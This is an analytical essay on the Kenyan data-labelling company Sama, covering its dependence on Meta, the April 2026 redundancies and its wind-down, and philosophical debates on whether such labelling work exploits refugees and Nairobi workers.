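A worker on a one-week contract and one with a permanent job could give the same answers to the trial's questions about income and hours. The interviews show how this difference affected workers, who put up with unpaid overtime and kept quiet about harassment because they were afraid of being put on the bench. The interviews also show that many contracts were much shorter than the yearly ones senior managers described.

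Testimony cannot show how many people had these experiences. One worker said that "most" managers had girlfriends among the junior staff, but a single employee could not have known this about every team. Several people may also have described the same incident.

Perrigo interviewed four of the roughly 36 workers on the OpenAI project, and all four reported mental harm. If only 18 of the 36 had been harmed, four workers chosen at random would still all come from that group about one time in 20, so even a random sample of four would not be enough to tell reliably whether half the team had been harmed or all of it. These four had also agreed to speak to a journalist, and people who had been harmed may have been more willing to do so, though others may have been too distressed or frightened to talk.

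An anonymous survey of workers chosen at random from the payroll could have given a much better estimate, but Sama did not let Fairwork survey all its staff in 2025.

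## Reliance on a few clients and the company's closure in 2026

Labelling jobs at Sama lasted only as long as clients kept sending work. Its clients had included Microsoft, Sony, Walmart and NASA, but by 2026 roughly a third of its Kenyan jobs depended on Meta. When Meta ended one contract that spring, Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi, and within seven months it was liquidating its assets. Press reports on the redundancies do not identify any of the affected employees as refugees.

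### Why one cancellation puts so many people out of work

Clients can quickly move standard labelling work to another provider. They own the images and know from earlier batches what a good answer looks like, and a new provider can train its staff within weeks. Samasource's introductory course in Nairobi took ten days. Splitting jobs into narrow questions let the company hire people with no experience, but also made them easy for clients to replace.

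The workers cannot move so easily. Two years of outlining vans in street scenes makes a worker fast and accurate, but few Nairobi employers outside the outsourcing industry will pay for that skill. About 35,000 people worked in Kenyan outsourcing in 2025, according to The Star's *Can Kenya attract the outsourcing jobs of the AI future?* (2025). Sama's redundancies equalled about 3 per cent of that total, and the people laid off were in the same city and had similar experience.

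A job market can absorb ordinary departures more easily because they are spread out. At the time of the trial, entry-level staff stayed for 25 months on average, so a group of 1,108 would normally lose about 44 people a month. The redundancies instead put about two years' worth of leavers on the job market at once. They also faced many competitors. In 2023, Sama's managers had spoken of 40,000 applicants and up to 1,000 experienced workers waiting for work.

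### The contracts Sama lost in 2022 and 2023

According to Vota, Meta first hired Samasource to label data in 2017, and about 1,500 staff did the work. That number probably describes a later year or includes other sites, because Samasource had only slightly more than 1,000 workers in its Nairobi building in 2018. Samasource began moderating content for Facebook in 2019.

Sama's first well-documented loss of a client was small. It stopped working for OpenAI in early 2022 over what it described as instructions to collect illegal images. It could move most of the roughly three dozen people involved to other work because its other projects employed far more people.

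In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop moderating content that March. Its moderation contract was worth $3.9 million in 2022, according to internal documents seen by TIME. Sama blamed the "current economic climate" and said it wanted to concentrate on computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. It promised severance pay, but did not disclose the amounts, and 12 months of well-being support.

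Sama said the closure affected about 3 per cent of its staff. If about 200 people lost their jobs, as news reports said, Sama's total workforce would have been nearly 6,700. It had only 2,000 to 4,000 employees in East Africa that year, and 200 jobs would be 5 to 10 per cent of that workforce. Sama may have also counted people outside East Africa or between contracts.

Sama and Meta both described the exit as Sama's decision. Foxglove, a British legal campaign group that supported the moderators, blamed Meta and called the redundancies union-busting. Foxglove said that Majorel would take over the moderation, and Tech-ish later described reports that the work had moved to Accra, in Ghana, through another outsourcing firm, Teleperformance. If those reports are right, Meta moved the work to another country even though it required particular African languages. Drawing boxes around cars doesn't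 require those languages, so it should be easier to move.

### Private footage from Meta's smart glasses

On 27 February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that Sama's workers in Kenya were seeing intimate footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta's AI glasses* says Sama hired the workers on contract to help train Meta's AI systems.

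One worker described videos of people undressing or using the toilet, and thought that "if they knew they wouldn't be recording". Workers also saw financial documents. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that the footage came from users who had opted into sharing data for AI training. These users may not have expected a person in Nairobi to watch their videos, and other people in the videos may not have agreed to anything.

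Plaintiffs soon filed a federal lawsuit in the United States, alleging that Meta's privacy marketing concealed the human review and that some workers could see faces Meta claimed to have anonymised. A Meta spokesperson disputed the allegations and told Fortune (2026) in September that the company would fight them. Kenya's data protection regulator had confirmed on 31 March that it was investigating on its own initiative.

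### The redundancy notices of April 2026

Sama issued the layoff notices on 16 April. It said Meta had formally ended a "major engagement at its Nairobi office", according to AP's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). Most of the affected employees worked on it. Sama had tried to keep the work but could not get an extension. Its country lead, Annepeace Alwala, told Capital FM that such changes were normal in the industry because "client programs evolve".

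Nzomo (2026), in *BPO giant Samasource to cut over 1,000 jobs after Meta ends contract*, says the contract covered both moderation and data annotation. AP says Sama had stopped doing moderation for Meta and was labelling data. AP is more likely to be right, because its account fits Sama's 2023 announcement.

Meta's reason for ending the contract is unclear. Meta told AP that it required contractors to pay above the industry standard in their markets, but AP reports no explanation from Meta for the decision. HapaKenya reported speculation that Meta was retreating from the smart-glasses controversy. The timing is consistent with this, since the notices came 48 days after the Swedish reports and 16 days after the regulator confirmed its investigation. But it is not known whether the cancelled contract covered the glasses footage, and Meta could have made the decision before the reports appeared.

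The Oversight Lab, a digital rights group, said Sama had reportedly told staff to leave the premises by 22 April, six days after the notice. The group called this unlawful in a statement that HapaKenya (2026) published, and began advising the workers on their legal options.

Section 40 of Kenya's Employment Act, which Sama said it was following, entitles redundant employees to a month's notice or a month's pay instead, plus severance pay of at least 15 days' wages for each completed year of service. Sama could therefore have sent people home after six days and still paid them for the full month. The law also requires employers to give warning of redundancies and select people fairly, so making these payments would not be enough to show that Sama complied.

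A worker with 25 months' service has completed two years and would be due 30 days' severance pay, which is about 30,800 shillings ($238) on Sama's lowest salary. But many workers had a series of fixed-term contracts, and Fairwork had found that Sama paid no severance when a contract expired without renewal. Two people on the same team might therefore have received very different amounts, depending on when their contracts were due to end.

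*Kenya court says restructuring alone cannot justify layoffs* (Ndege, 2026) describes a ruling from that summer which made redundancies harder to defend and could affect start-ups across the country. The ruling would probably have helped Sama's former employees only a little, because losing the client that supplied the work is a stronger reason for redundancy than an internal reorganisation.

### The wind-down

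In April Sama said it would continue its core work for other clients. On 9 November Perrigo reported that Sama was winding down its operations and had cited lawsuits in its letter to creditors. It is unclear when work ended in Nairobi and Gulu, or whether both centres had closed by 9 November. Sama had already left Kampala. It raised its lowest salary there in August 2025, but by December Fairwork was describing Kampala as a former site.

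There is also no public record of whether the Nairobi staff received all their notice and severance pay, or of where they went next. The question of pay is pressing because, in a liquidation, the company's assets are sold and the money is divided among its creditors in an order set by law. Unpaid wages usually rank ahead of ordinary debts, up to a limit. A claim for damages that no court has yet decided, such as the moderators', is in a much weaker position.

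### Did the lawsuits close the company?

The lawsuits could damage Sama long before a judgment. It had to pay lawyers, and any investor or lender had to consider the $1.6 billion that one group of moderators was seeking, about 400 times the annual value of the moderation contract. A court might award only a small fraction of that, but nobody could predict the amount. Sama had reduced the risk somewhat. After court-ordered mediation failed in 2023, it said it had settled separately with about 60 moderators, according to a news report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

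The timing suggests that the lawsuits alone did not close Sama. The company had been in court since May 2022 and still had more than 3,000 workers in Kenya three years later. Its liquidation became public less than seven months after it announced the loss of the Meta contract. Sama's managers also had a reason to emphasise the lawsuits, because the other explanations involved their own decisions more directly.

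The effect of losing a large client depends on the costs that remain. Suppose an invented company has sales of $100, including $37 from its largest client. Wages and other costs that stop when the work stops take 60 per cent of sales. Offices, software and managers cost another $35, leaving a profit of $5. Without that client, the company has sales of $63, spends $37.80 on doing the work and still spends $35 on offices, software and managers, so it loses $9.80. To break even, it would have to cut that $35 by 28 per cent.

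Sama's accounts are not public, so the real figures may have been better or worse, and Meta's share of revenue could have differed from its share of jobs. But the example shows how a company could keep nearly two-thirds of its business and still fail, especially if the lawsuits discouraged investors who might have covered its losses while it found new clients. The loss of Meta's work, combined with this difficulty in raising money, is the most plausible explanation for the closure.

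The reason Sama closed also matters for Kenyan law. Workers who petitioned against the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill said that President Ruto had promised in December 2024 to protect Sama from lawsuits, according to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Oversight Lab said in April 2026 that the Senate had passed the bill. Such a law might have saved jobs if lawsuits closed Sama, though it would have denied injured workers a remedy. It would have saved few jobs if Sama closed because it lost Meta as a client.

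### Management decisions

Sama's managers chose to rely on Meta, and for years this had benefits. Large contracts meant long projects, and Fairwork found in 2025 that Sama was matching employees' contracts to the length of their projects. A company with dozens of small clients might have had more people without work between orders. But Sama had seen in 2023 how much harm losing one Meta contract could do, and three years later more than 1,000 of its jobs still depended on another.

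The decision to concentrate on images also looks costly in hindsight. When Sama left content moderation, it also gave up natural language processing work, which involved labelling text for systems that handle human language. It announced this in January 2023, about six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, just as technology companies were starting to invest heavily in such systems. By 2025 Sama had partly reversed the decision and was again supplying data for generative AI and evaluating models. Leaving was still defensible, because the managers had not known how quickly the market would change and OpenAI's text project had harmed workers.

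Vota, who had promoted microwork in 2011 as a way out of poverty, argues that two funders, the Rockefeller Foundation and the IFC, also failed to account for the risk of a client leaving. Three years after the IFC examined Sama's plans to expand in Uganda, the company had only about 300 workers there.

### Is demand for simple labelling falling?

Meta may have needed fewer workers because AI systems can now do some of the labelling that people used to do. Outsource Accelerator, a trade site, connects the Nairobi redundancies with job cuts at Meta, Amazon and other companies that cited productivity gains from AI. This connection is a reasonable guess but not evidence that Meta automated this particular contract. The Swedish reports show that people in Kenya were still reviewing footage for Meta shortly before Sama lost the work.

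Companies also still wanted human judgments later that year. In September, *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that contractors had lost their places on ChatGPT projects because they used AI for evaluation tasks. The project's rules banned ChatGPT and even the writing aid Grammarly. There would have been little reason to pay people for this work if a model's answers had been good enough.

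Companies may be starting to want different people for this work. Two months after Sama's notices, *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reported that Meta had drafted its own engineers to label data and that they were in open revolt over it. Engineers cost far more than annotators in Nairobi, so Meta presumably wanted technical knowledge that ordinary annotators lacked.

Specialist work is not secure either. In December 2026 Scale AI, a data company partly owned by Meta, cut dozens of jobs from the team that helps refine models for OpenAI, Google and other laboratories. Scale said it was still investing in that business (Faisal, 2026, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*).

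Scale also gave Meta another possible source of labels. Scale's platform for small tasks, Remotasks, had once used Kenyan workers, and the Oversight Lab says Remotasks disabled their accounts without notice and left many unpaid. It is unknown whether Meta moved any of Sama's work to Scale. Demand for simple labelling may well have fallen, but the loss of Meta as a client is a better-supported explanation for Sama's closure.

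### Were the jobs a step to better ones?

Samasource told a meeting in New York in 2017 that it wanted workers to gain skills and leave for better jobs within two years, making room for new recruits. The trial gives this some support, because the small group who had left Samasource by the final survey were earning more than the control group. But those people left one at a time, and many presumably chose when to go.

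The 1,108 people in April 2026 had no such choice, and they entered a weakening job market. *Kenyan companies cut jobs after 15-month hiring streak* (Ndege, 2026) reported that Kenyan businesses cut jobs in May for the first time in 15 months. Other employers might have valued experience at Sama, but it was less of an advantage when hundreds of applicants had it.

Some workers had stayed at Sama for years. One, whom Fairwork calls David, had worked there since 2021 on repeated fixed-term contracts. A worker in Uganda knew colleagues who had stayed for more than ten years and had no savings. Two accounts are too few to establish what was typical, and Fairwork's sample favoured current and recent staff, so it was less likely to include people who had found better jobs.

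The jobs could still have done people good even if they did not lead to other work. Two years of wages can pay school fees or clear a debt, and a later redundancy does not undo that. Kenya's social security records could help to show whether the work experience also helped people afterwards, because employers report contributions for their staff each month. Researchers could use the records to see how many of the 1,108 found formal work within a year, though not how many turned to informal jobs.

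A refugee in the same position would also have had to apply for a new work permit, because Kenya ties each permit to one job.

### Longer notice, severance funds and more clients

Longer notice would have given Sama time to move people to other projects and workers time to apply elsewhere while still earning. A client could agree to give three months' notice or pay the wages for that period. For 1,108 people on Sama's lowest salary, three months' pay comes to about $790,000, which would have been a serious expense for Sama but a trivial one for Meta. Fairwork has launched a certification scheme that encourages large technology companies to write its labour standards into suppliers' contracts, and those contracts could also include a notice period.

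A severance fund would protect workers even if the client refused to pay. If Sama had set aside one month's wages for each worker every year, each would have had three months' pay in the fund after three years. This would have added about 8 per cent to the wage bill, or roughly 4 per cent to clients' prices if wages were half the price. The money would need to be in a separate trust so that creditors could not claim it in a liquidation. Some workers might have preferred a raise, since Sama's lowest salary was below independent estimates of a living wage.

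A wider client base would have made losses smaller but more frequent. The table compares two imaginary companies, each with 3,000 workers and clients of equal size. Each client has a 10 per cent chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the others. Workers stay for 25 months on average, so about 120 leave each month even if no client does.

| | 3 clients | 12 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing at least one client in a year | 27% | 72% |
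| Chance of losing a third or more of the work | 27% | 3% |
| Jobs that depend on each client | 1,000 | 250 |
| Months of ordinary departures needed to absorb one loss | 8 | 2 |

Both companies lose the same amount of work on average. The one with 12 clients can usually cope by pausing hiring for two months and moving people between projects, much as Sama did for most of the OpenAI team. The other would have to pause hiring for eight months and pay hundreds of people who had no work, so it would probably dismiss them.

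Most of Sama's large customers were American companies, and a recession, a scandal at Sama or a better labelling model could have led several to leave in the same year. Having more clients would have protected its workers well against a decision by Meta alone, but much less against a fall in demand across the industry.

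## Arguments over whether the work is exploitation

Most of the people Sama laid off in April 2026 probably needed their jobs, but that does not settle whether the company had treated them fairly, because an employer can exploit someone who is glad to have the work. Philosophers have discussed this kind of exploitation mainly in relation to sweatshops. Their arguments also apply to data labelling, but they lead to different conclusions for refugees in Dadaab and employees in Nairobi.

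### How a deal can exploit the person it benefits

Exploiting people, in the sense used here, means taking unfair advantage of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) contrasts this with exploiting a weakness in a chess opponent's defence, which is not wrong. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what makes an advantage unfair.

Some exploitation, such as slavery, leaves its victims worse off than if they had never met the exploiter. Alan Wertheimer, an American philosopher whose 1996 book on exploitation shaped the recent debate, also studied deals that leave both sides better off. *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation* (Zwolinski, 2007) describes one of Wertheimer's examples, a court case in which a tugboat's master offered a rope to a ship in distress, but only for £1,000. The ship's master agreed, then sued and got £800 back. Paying £1,000 was far better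 for the ship's owner than getting no rescue, but Wertheimer still considered the price exploitative, because he compared it with the reasonable sum for which the tug's master ought to have helped.

Suppose a refugee's best alternative pays $0.50 a day, as camp labour did in 2009, and a day of labelling is worth $10 to a client after all costs except the worker's pay. Any daily wage between $0.50 and $10 then benefits both the refugee and the client.

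| Daily wage | Refugee's gain | Client's gain | Refugee's share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.60 | $0.10 | $9.40 | 1% |
| $2.00 | $1.50 | $8.00 | 16% |
| $5.25 | $4.75 | $4.75 | 50% |
| $9.00 | $8.50 | $1.00 | 89% |

The total gain is $9.50 at every wage in the table, and the wage determines how the two sides split it. Both have reason to accept any of these wages, even 60 cents, so we cannot tell which wage is fair from the fact that both sides benefit.

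Dividing the gain equally, at $5.25, is an obvious proposal, but it gives strange results when one side needs the deal desperately. The encyclopedia gives the example of a lost hiker who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water and values her life at $1 million. She gets 99.9 per cent of the combined gain, yet the seller seems to be exploiting her.

The mathematician John Nash instead proposed choosing the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, measured by how much each side values them. If every dollar matters equally to both, the product is (w − 0.50) × (10 − w), where w is the wage, and it is largest at $5.25. But a very poor worker values the first extra dollar more than the fifth. If the value of her gain grows with its square root, the product is √(w − 0.50) × (10 − w), which is largest at about $3.67. Nash's solution may describe realistically how people bargain, but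 it is a poor standard of fairness because the worker's greater need for money lowers her wage.

The client's alternatives also matter. If equally good labellers in another country would do the work for $3, the client has no commercial reason to pay the refugee more, however much the labels are worth. Competition between poor workers can therefore give the client most of the gain, even if nobody makes a threat.

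Wertheimer's own standard was the price that well-informed buyers and sellers, under no special pressure, would agree on in a competitive market. It suits the tugboat case because the ship could not seek other offers. The refugees in Dadaab in 2009 also had very few buyers for online work. CrowdFlower's ordinary rates could have served as the competitive price, and by this standard Samasource would have exploited the refugees if it had used their isolation to pay them less. But where many people compete for simple work, a competitive wage can be very low, and Wertheimer accepted that such a price might not be just in a wider sense.

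### The defence from workers' choices

By 2009 some critics were calling Samasource a "virtual sweatshop". Janah told Boing Boing that she found this "very funny". She described the work as "the ultimate creme de la creme job" for people who might otherwise toil in a quarry or a field, and said it empowered people who had heard all their lives that they were worth nothing.

Her main argument was that the workers' alternatives were worse. They may well have been, but so was the alternative for the ship's owner, who preferred paying £1,000 to losing the ship. Her argument rebuts the charge of exploitation only if a job that is better than the alternatives cannot be exploitative.

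Zwolinski, a philosopher at the University of San Diego, has developed this kind of defence more carefully:

1. Most sweatshop workers choose their jobs, though from very few options.
2. Their choice is strong evidence that they prefer the job to the other options.
3. Taking the job away would therefore probably harm them.
4. The choice is also free enough that taking the job away would violate their autonomy, their right to run their own lives.
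5. Other things being equal, it is wrong to harm people or violate their autonomy.
6. Other things being equal, it is therefore wrong to take such jobs away.

Zwolinski's conclusion is mainly about what outsiders, such as governments and boycotters, should do. He does not claim that workers' consent makes an employer's conduct admirable, or even permissible.

He also argues that people's choices still matter when someone has unjustly restricted them. If a kidnapper asks his prisoner which of two meals she wants and then gives her the other, he wrongs her again. The same reasoning applies to the camps, where Kenyan law had left refugees few ways to earn money. An outsider who closed an online-work project would have taken away one of them.

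Defenders of sweatshops also rely on the non-worseness claim, which is that dealing with people cannot be morally worse than leaving them alone if the deal benefits them, they agree to it and it harms nobody else. Zwolinski's example is Nike's Indonesian factory, where workers earned 5,200 rupiahs a day in 1996 while a typical farm worker earned 2,000. Few people blamed Nike for doing nothing for the farm workers, so he finds it odd to blame the company for helping the factory workers too little. Similarly, most technology companies in San Francisco sent no work to Dadaab, and nobody accused them of exploiting refugees.

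The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the claim can also support the harsher conclusion that staying away is worse than people usually think. If so, the rich companies that ignored the camps would deserve more blame, and Samasource would not necessarily deserve less.

### Do workers have a claim to a larger share?

Kates (2022), in *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim*, objects that defenders of sweatshops treat wages as gifts. Somebody who bakes a cake alone can decide how much to give a neighbour. But if one person supplies the oven and ingredients and the other does the baking, the cake belongs to both. Each has a claim to a share in proportion to their contribution, so the person with the oven cannot simply decide how much the baker gets.

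This is a strong reply to the comparison with charity. Samasource's slogan, "Give work", suggested a gift, but its clients received something valuable in return. However, Kates deliberately leaves open how large each side's share should be. The labellers' collective contribution looks large because a client cannot train a driving system without labels, but each person's contribution looks tiny because the client can easily replace any one labeller. The cake example therefore supports a fair division but does not identify a fair wage between $0.50 and $10.

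Kates also denies that a worker's agreement to low pay settles the matter, because a worker who accepts too little weakens the position of others holding out for more. According to Kates, the philosopher Erik Malmqvist makes a related objection to the non-worseness claim, that deals that benefit both sides often harm third parties.

Such harm is plausible in Nairobi, where Sama had far more applicants than jobs. The objection is weaker in Dadaab, because refugees hired there would mostly have undercut labellers elsewhere, many of whom were less poor and free to look for other jobs. Asking refugees to turn down work for the benefit of those labellers would be hard to justify.

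### A duty to meet workers' needs

In *Needs Exploitation*, Snyder (2008) argues that everybody has a general duty to help people in need and can usually choose whom to help and when, but that employing somebody turns this into a specific duty to that person. The employer must give up as much of its gain as is reasonably possible until the worker can afford a decent minimum standard of living, which requires something like a living wage.

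The duty depends on how much the worker relies on the job. Somebody who pays a neighbour's child to wash a car does not owe the child a pension. Employers may keep enough to live well, though not in luxury, and need not raise wages so far that the business fails. Snyder contrasts Bill, a billionaire who pays very little and lives in great luxury, with Debbie, who wants to pay more but would be ruined by her competitors. Bill exploits his workers and Debbie does not, though she should look for cheaper ways to help hers, such as subsidised food.

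Sama looked more like Debbie, because its clients could easily move their work elsewhere. Its subsidised meals were also the kind of benefit Snyder recommends. Its largest clients looked more like Bill, but they did not employ the workers. Snyder's theory therefore places the clearest duty on the company that could least afford it. The theory would cover the clients only if their control over prices and conditions counted as a relationship like employment.

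Snyder's theory also implies that Samasource owed the refugees it trained in Dadaab less than its Nairobi staff, although many of the refugees were probably poorer. A full-time annotator in Nairobi might depend on Sama for everything, whereas the trainees received aid and Samasource planned only short-term work for most of them. A smaller obligation to the trainees is reasonable for pensions or health insurance but much less convincing for hourly pay.

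In a reply to Snyder, Zwolinski imagines a company called Clean Hands that stays out of poor countries because hiring people there would oblige it to pay them more. If a company owes this duty only to people it employs, it can avoid the duty by not hiring them. Snyder's allowance for competition reduces this problem for firms like Debbie's. A very profitable firm would still have a reason to stay away, and its general duty to help the poor would not require it to help anyone in Dadaab in particular.

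### Respect for workers

The philosopher Ruth Sample argues that exploitation is wrong because it shows a lack of respect. In her view, people fail to respect others by neglecting their needs, taking advantage of an injustice done to them, or buying and selling what nobody should treat as a commodity. This could explain why exploiting people often seems worse than ignoring them, even when it leaves them better off, since the exploiter sees their need and uses it to make money.

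Zwolinski replies that workers consent to their wages and that ignoring people shows even less regard for them than hiring them does. His argument is fairly persuasive about pay, since Janah had at least as much respect for refugees as an executive in San Francisco who never thought about them.

Sample's view is more useful for judging how managers treat the people they employ. Even Zwolinski, a leading defender of sweatshops, accepts that managers exploit workers when they use their power to violate workers' rights, such as by sexually abusing them. If the allegations of sexual harassment at Sama are true, the managers involved exploited workers by his standard too, and better pay would not have excused it.

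### When the law removes the alternatives

Most of the sweatshop debate concerns people whose other options are bad because they live in a poor country. In Dadaab, Kenya's rules on camps and work permits also limited refugees' other options.

The philosopher Hillel Steiner argues that exploitation occurs when an employer gains more, and a worker gains less, than they would have without an earlier injustice, even if someone else committed it. On his account, a wage of $2 an hour is exploitative if workers earn so little only because somebody has unjustly deprived them of other jobs, but not if they earn it because they have few skills or because many people want the job, however poor they are.

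In the bargaining example, suppose the refugee could earn $4 a day in Nairobi if the law allowed her to go there. Splitting the gain equally would then give her $7 a day, halfway between $4 and $10, instead of $5.25, and the client would gain $3 instead of $4.75. The law therefore transfers $1.75 a day from the refugee to the client. On Steiner's view, if that law is unjust, a client that pays $5.25 exploits her, even though it splits the gain equally and had nothing to do with the law.

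The charge that Kenya's law was unjust is plausible, though open to argument. Many countries limit foreigners' access to jobs, but an economic migrant who cannot get a permit can usually go home, whereas a refugee often cannot do so safely. The permit rules, combined with the requirement to live in camps, left refugees almost no lawful way to earn a living.

Even then, an employer that benefits from an injustice may not be exploiting anyone. Zwolinski gives the example of a builder who charges the normal price to rebuild a house that an arsonist burned down. The builder profits from the crime but takes no unfair advantage of the owner. Whether an employer is exploiting workers seems to depend mainly on whether it uses the injustice to get better terms.

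A practical test of exploitation in online work is whether the company would pay a refugee less than an equally good worker who was free to leave, because the refugee cannot go elsewhere. A platform that offers everyone the same rate passes this test. Without pay records from Dadaab, nobody can apply it to Samasource with confidence. Aid agencies' lower pay for refugee "incentive workers" is a clearer case.

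One objection to the test is that a single worldwide rate may be low partly because other workers also face unjust restrictions. The philosopher Robert Goodin thinks it is wrong to take advantage of vulnerable people, regardless of whether an unjust law or a bad harvest made them vulnerable. On his view, Kenya's law gives the state a share of the blame but does not reduce the employer's duty to the refugee.

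An employer is much harder to defend if it helped to restrict workers' options. Zwolinski accepts that his argument fails, as stated, when sweatshops make it harder for workers to form unions elsewhere in the economy. There is no sign that Samasource supported encampment, and easier permits would have helped it hire refugees. The moderators' allegation that Meta had them blacklisted is more serious because, if it is true, Meta made their alternatives worse.

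Iris Marion Young, a political philosopher, was more concerned with who should change unjust institutions. In Snyder's summary, this responsibility depends on people's connection to the injustice, their power and their privilege. It concerns what they should do next, so Samasource could have had some responsibility for changing Kenya's permit rules without being to blame for them. It could, for example, have pressed officials to let its trainees work. Clients such as Google had far more influence. A weakness of Young's approach is that when so many people share a responsibility, each can leave it to the others. It also does not determine a fair wage.

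### Phil Jones on refugees and surplus labour

In a 2021 essay for Rest of World, Phil Jones describes online work in camps as part of a larger system that uses people shut out of ordinary employment. He argues that microwork programmes choose people hit by war and economic collapse because they are desperate and hardly in a position to protest about low pay. He compares this to prison labour in the United States and calls it "something like a refugee-industrial complex". He concedes that microwork is safer than the worst informal work and sometimes pays better.

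The comparison with prisons is only partly right. Jones describes American prisoners whose sentences compel them to work for little or no pay. Refugees in Dadaab were not legally required to label images, though the law kept them out of most other jobs. The term "complex" also suggests a large industry, whereas Samasource's project there was tiny.

Samasource deliberately sought out poor people, as Jones says, but every impact-sourcing company does that. It is harder to establish whether Samasource used their poverty to keep wages down. Janah's later defence of the company's wages gives Jones some support, because she compared them with what workers had earned before rather than with the value of their work to clients.

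Jones's book *Work Without the Worker* adds an argument about secrecy. It describes how Google used Figure Eight (formerly CrowdFlower) to get drone images labelled for the US Department of Defense, while the workers did not know whom they were working for or why. Many platforms also give workers no way to contact each other. It is hard for a refugee to refuse 60 cents if she does not know that her work is worth $10 a day or what others earn for it.

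This criticism fits open platforms better than Samasource's delivery centres, where workers sat together and learned something about each project. But being able to talk to colleagues did not give the moderators who formed the Alliance in Nairobi much bargaining power.

Jones told DigiLabour that he wants a future with more free time and a basic income, a regular payment made to people whether or not they work. A basic income would also address the bargaining problem, because a refugee who received one could wait longer for a better offer.

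### Technology, aid and colonial relations

Mirca Madianou, a scholar of digital media and migration, uses the term "technocolonialism" for a related problem in humanitarian aid. In a 2019 article of that name, she argues that digital technology, aid agencies and commercial interests together renew colonial relations of dependency. In her view, companies and agencies gain value from refugees' data and from testing new systems on them, which widens the power gap between refugees and the organisations that help them. Her argument is mainly about practices such as biometric registration, which identifies people by their fingerprints or eyes, not paid labelling.

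Dongus connects the biometric data that refugees in camps have to register with UNHCR to the work some of them then do labelling data for machine-learning systems. Other writers make a similar argument about the technology industry in general. Muldoon and colleagues cite Michael Kwet, who describes American companies' control of software, hardware and networks as a form of domination over poorer countries. Some workers see it this way too. At a meeting Koebler attended, one Kenyan data labeller, who was not speaking about the camps, said they were fighting "the British imperialist companies of today".

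This criticism is about control, so raising wages would not answer it. Outsiders designed the first Dadaab project, for example, and the refugees could do little when the work stopped. The Outline raised a similar worry about a scheme in which Refunite, an organisation that helps refugees find missing relatives, would pay refugees to train algorithms. It warned that more people could become subject to the whims of an increasingly monopolistic industry.

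Refugees in Dadaab already depended on outsiders for food and shelter, and earning money could make them less dependent. Members of the Dadaab Collective still rely on foreign platforms and some donor support, but they run their own agency and have more control than Samasource's trainees did. The colonial critique is therefore more convincing against particular projects than against online work in general.

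### Would refusing the work help refugees?

If a boycott had stopped the Dadaab project in 2009, the trainees would have gone back to badly paid camp labour or unemployment. By 2011 they were out of work anyway, and the project's end did not give them better options. This is the main reason to be wary of campaigns against such jobs.

One can consistently hold that a job is unfair and that outsiders should not interfere with it, a position that *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* (Faraci, 2019) defends. An employer may wrong its workers by paying them too little, even though a boycott would only make them poorer.

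Berkey (2020), in *The Value of Fairness and the Wrong of Wage Exploitation*, replies that it may sometimes be morally better to hire very poor people at unfair wages than better-off people at fair ones. Suppose a company can hire either a worker in Nairobi, raising their income from $10 to $12 a day, or a refugee in Dadaab, raising hers from $0.50 to $4. The job in Dadaab brings a larger gain to a poorer person, even if $4 is unfair. But if the company could easily pay the refugee $6, that comparison does not justify paying her $4.

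AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* reports that Kenyan data workers want better treatment, not an end to the jobs. A legal minimum for pay is one way to improve their treatment, but its effect depends on the client's alternatives. If the client pays 60 cents for work worth $10 and nobody else can do it, a $2 minimum still leaves the client with a gain of $8, so the job should survive. If labellers elsewhere charge $1.50, the client may hire them instead.

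Minimum rates are therefore safer for work with few competitors, such as interpreting between Somali and English, than for drawing boxes around cars. A minimum rate that covered suppliers in every country would reduce the risk for labellers too.

The philosopher Allen Wood suggests dealing with the vulnerability itself. Reliable food rations, cash or the right to work elsewhere would let refugees turn down bad offers without preventing them from accepting good ones.

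### Four questions about the same job

Critics and defenders of Samasource often disagree because they are answering different questions, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Question | Facts that help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Is the worker better off? | What similar people earn without the job, how long the work lasts and whether it causes harm |
| Is the pay enough to live on? | Take-home pay, local prices, family size and unpaid gaps between projects |
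| Is the division of gains fair? | The client's fee, the provider's costs, the value of the labels and pay for the same work elsewhere |
| Can the worker refuse or bargain? | Savings, aid, other employers, contract length, union rights and permit rules |

After watching a BBC programme about data work in Kenya, Norfield (2018), a critic of imperialism, accepted that a better living for slum dwellers was progress but objected that rich corporations took the main benefit. Both claims can be true. In the Nairobi trial, referrals to Samasource raised earnings, but the trial did not measure what its clients gained.

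A living wage does not determine whether the division is fair either. A client that makes an enormous profit from somebody's work might pay them enough to live on and still take an unfair share. Two very poor people can trade fairly even though neither can meet the other's needs.

The division of gains is the hardest of these matters to investigate. Clients rarely disclose what labels are worth to them, and even a known fee, such as OpenAI's, does not show what Sama had left after costs. Published fees and costs would show whether Sama or its clients could have paid more.

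Refugees in Dadaab and annotators in Nairobi differed in how easily they could refuse work or bargain. The refugees received food aid, so they could turn down a task without losing everything, but they had few other buyers for their work. The annotators could look for other employers, but those with debts and one-month contracts could not hold out for long. AlgorithmWatch adds that non-compete clauses and unrecognised skills make it hard for Kenyan data workers to leave the industry, where one accounting graduate had been stuck for eight years.

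A refugee who got a formal labelling job in Kenya would face a different problem, because each work permit is tied to one job. A worker who is dismissed after asking for better pay may also lose the right to work. Issuing more of these permits would help refugees get jobs but leave them little power to bargain. Permits that let them change employers would help them both get jobs and bargain.
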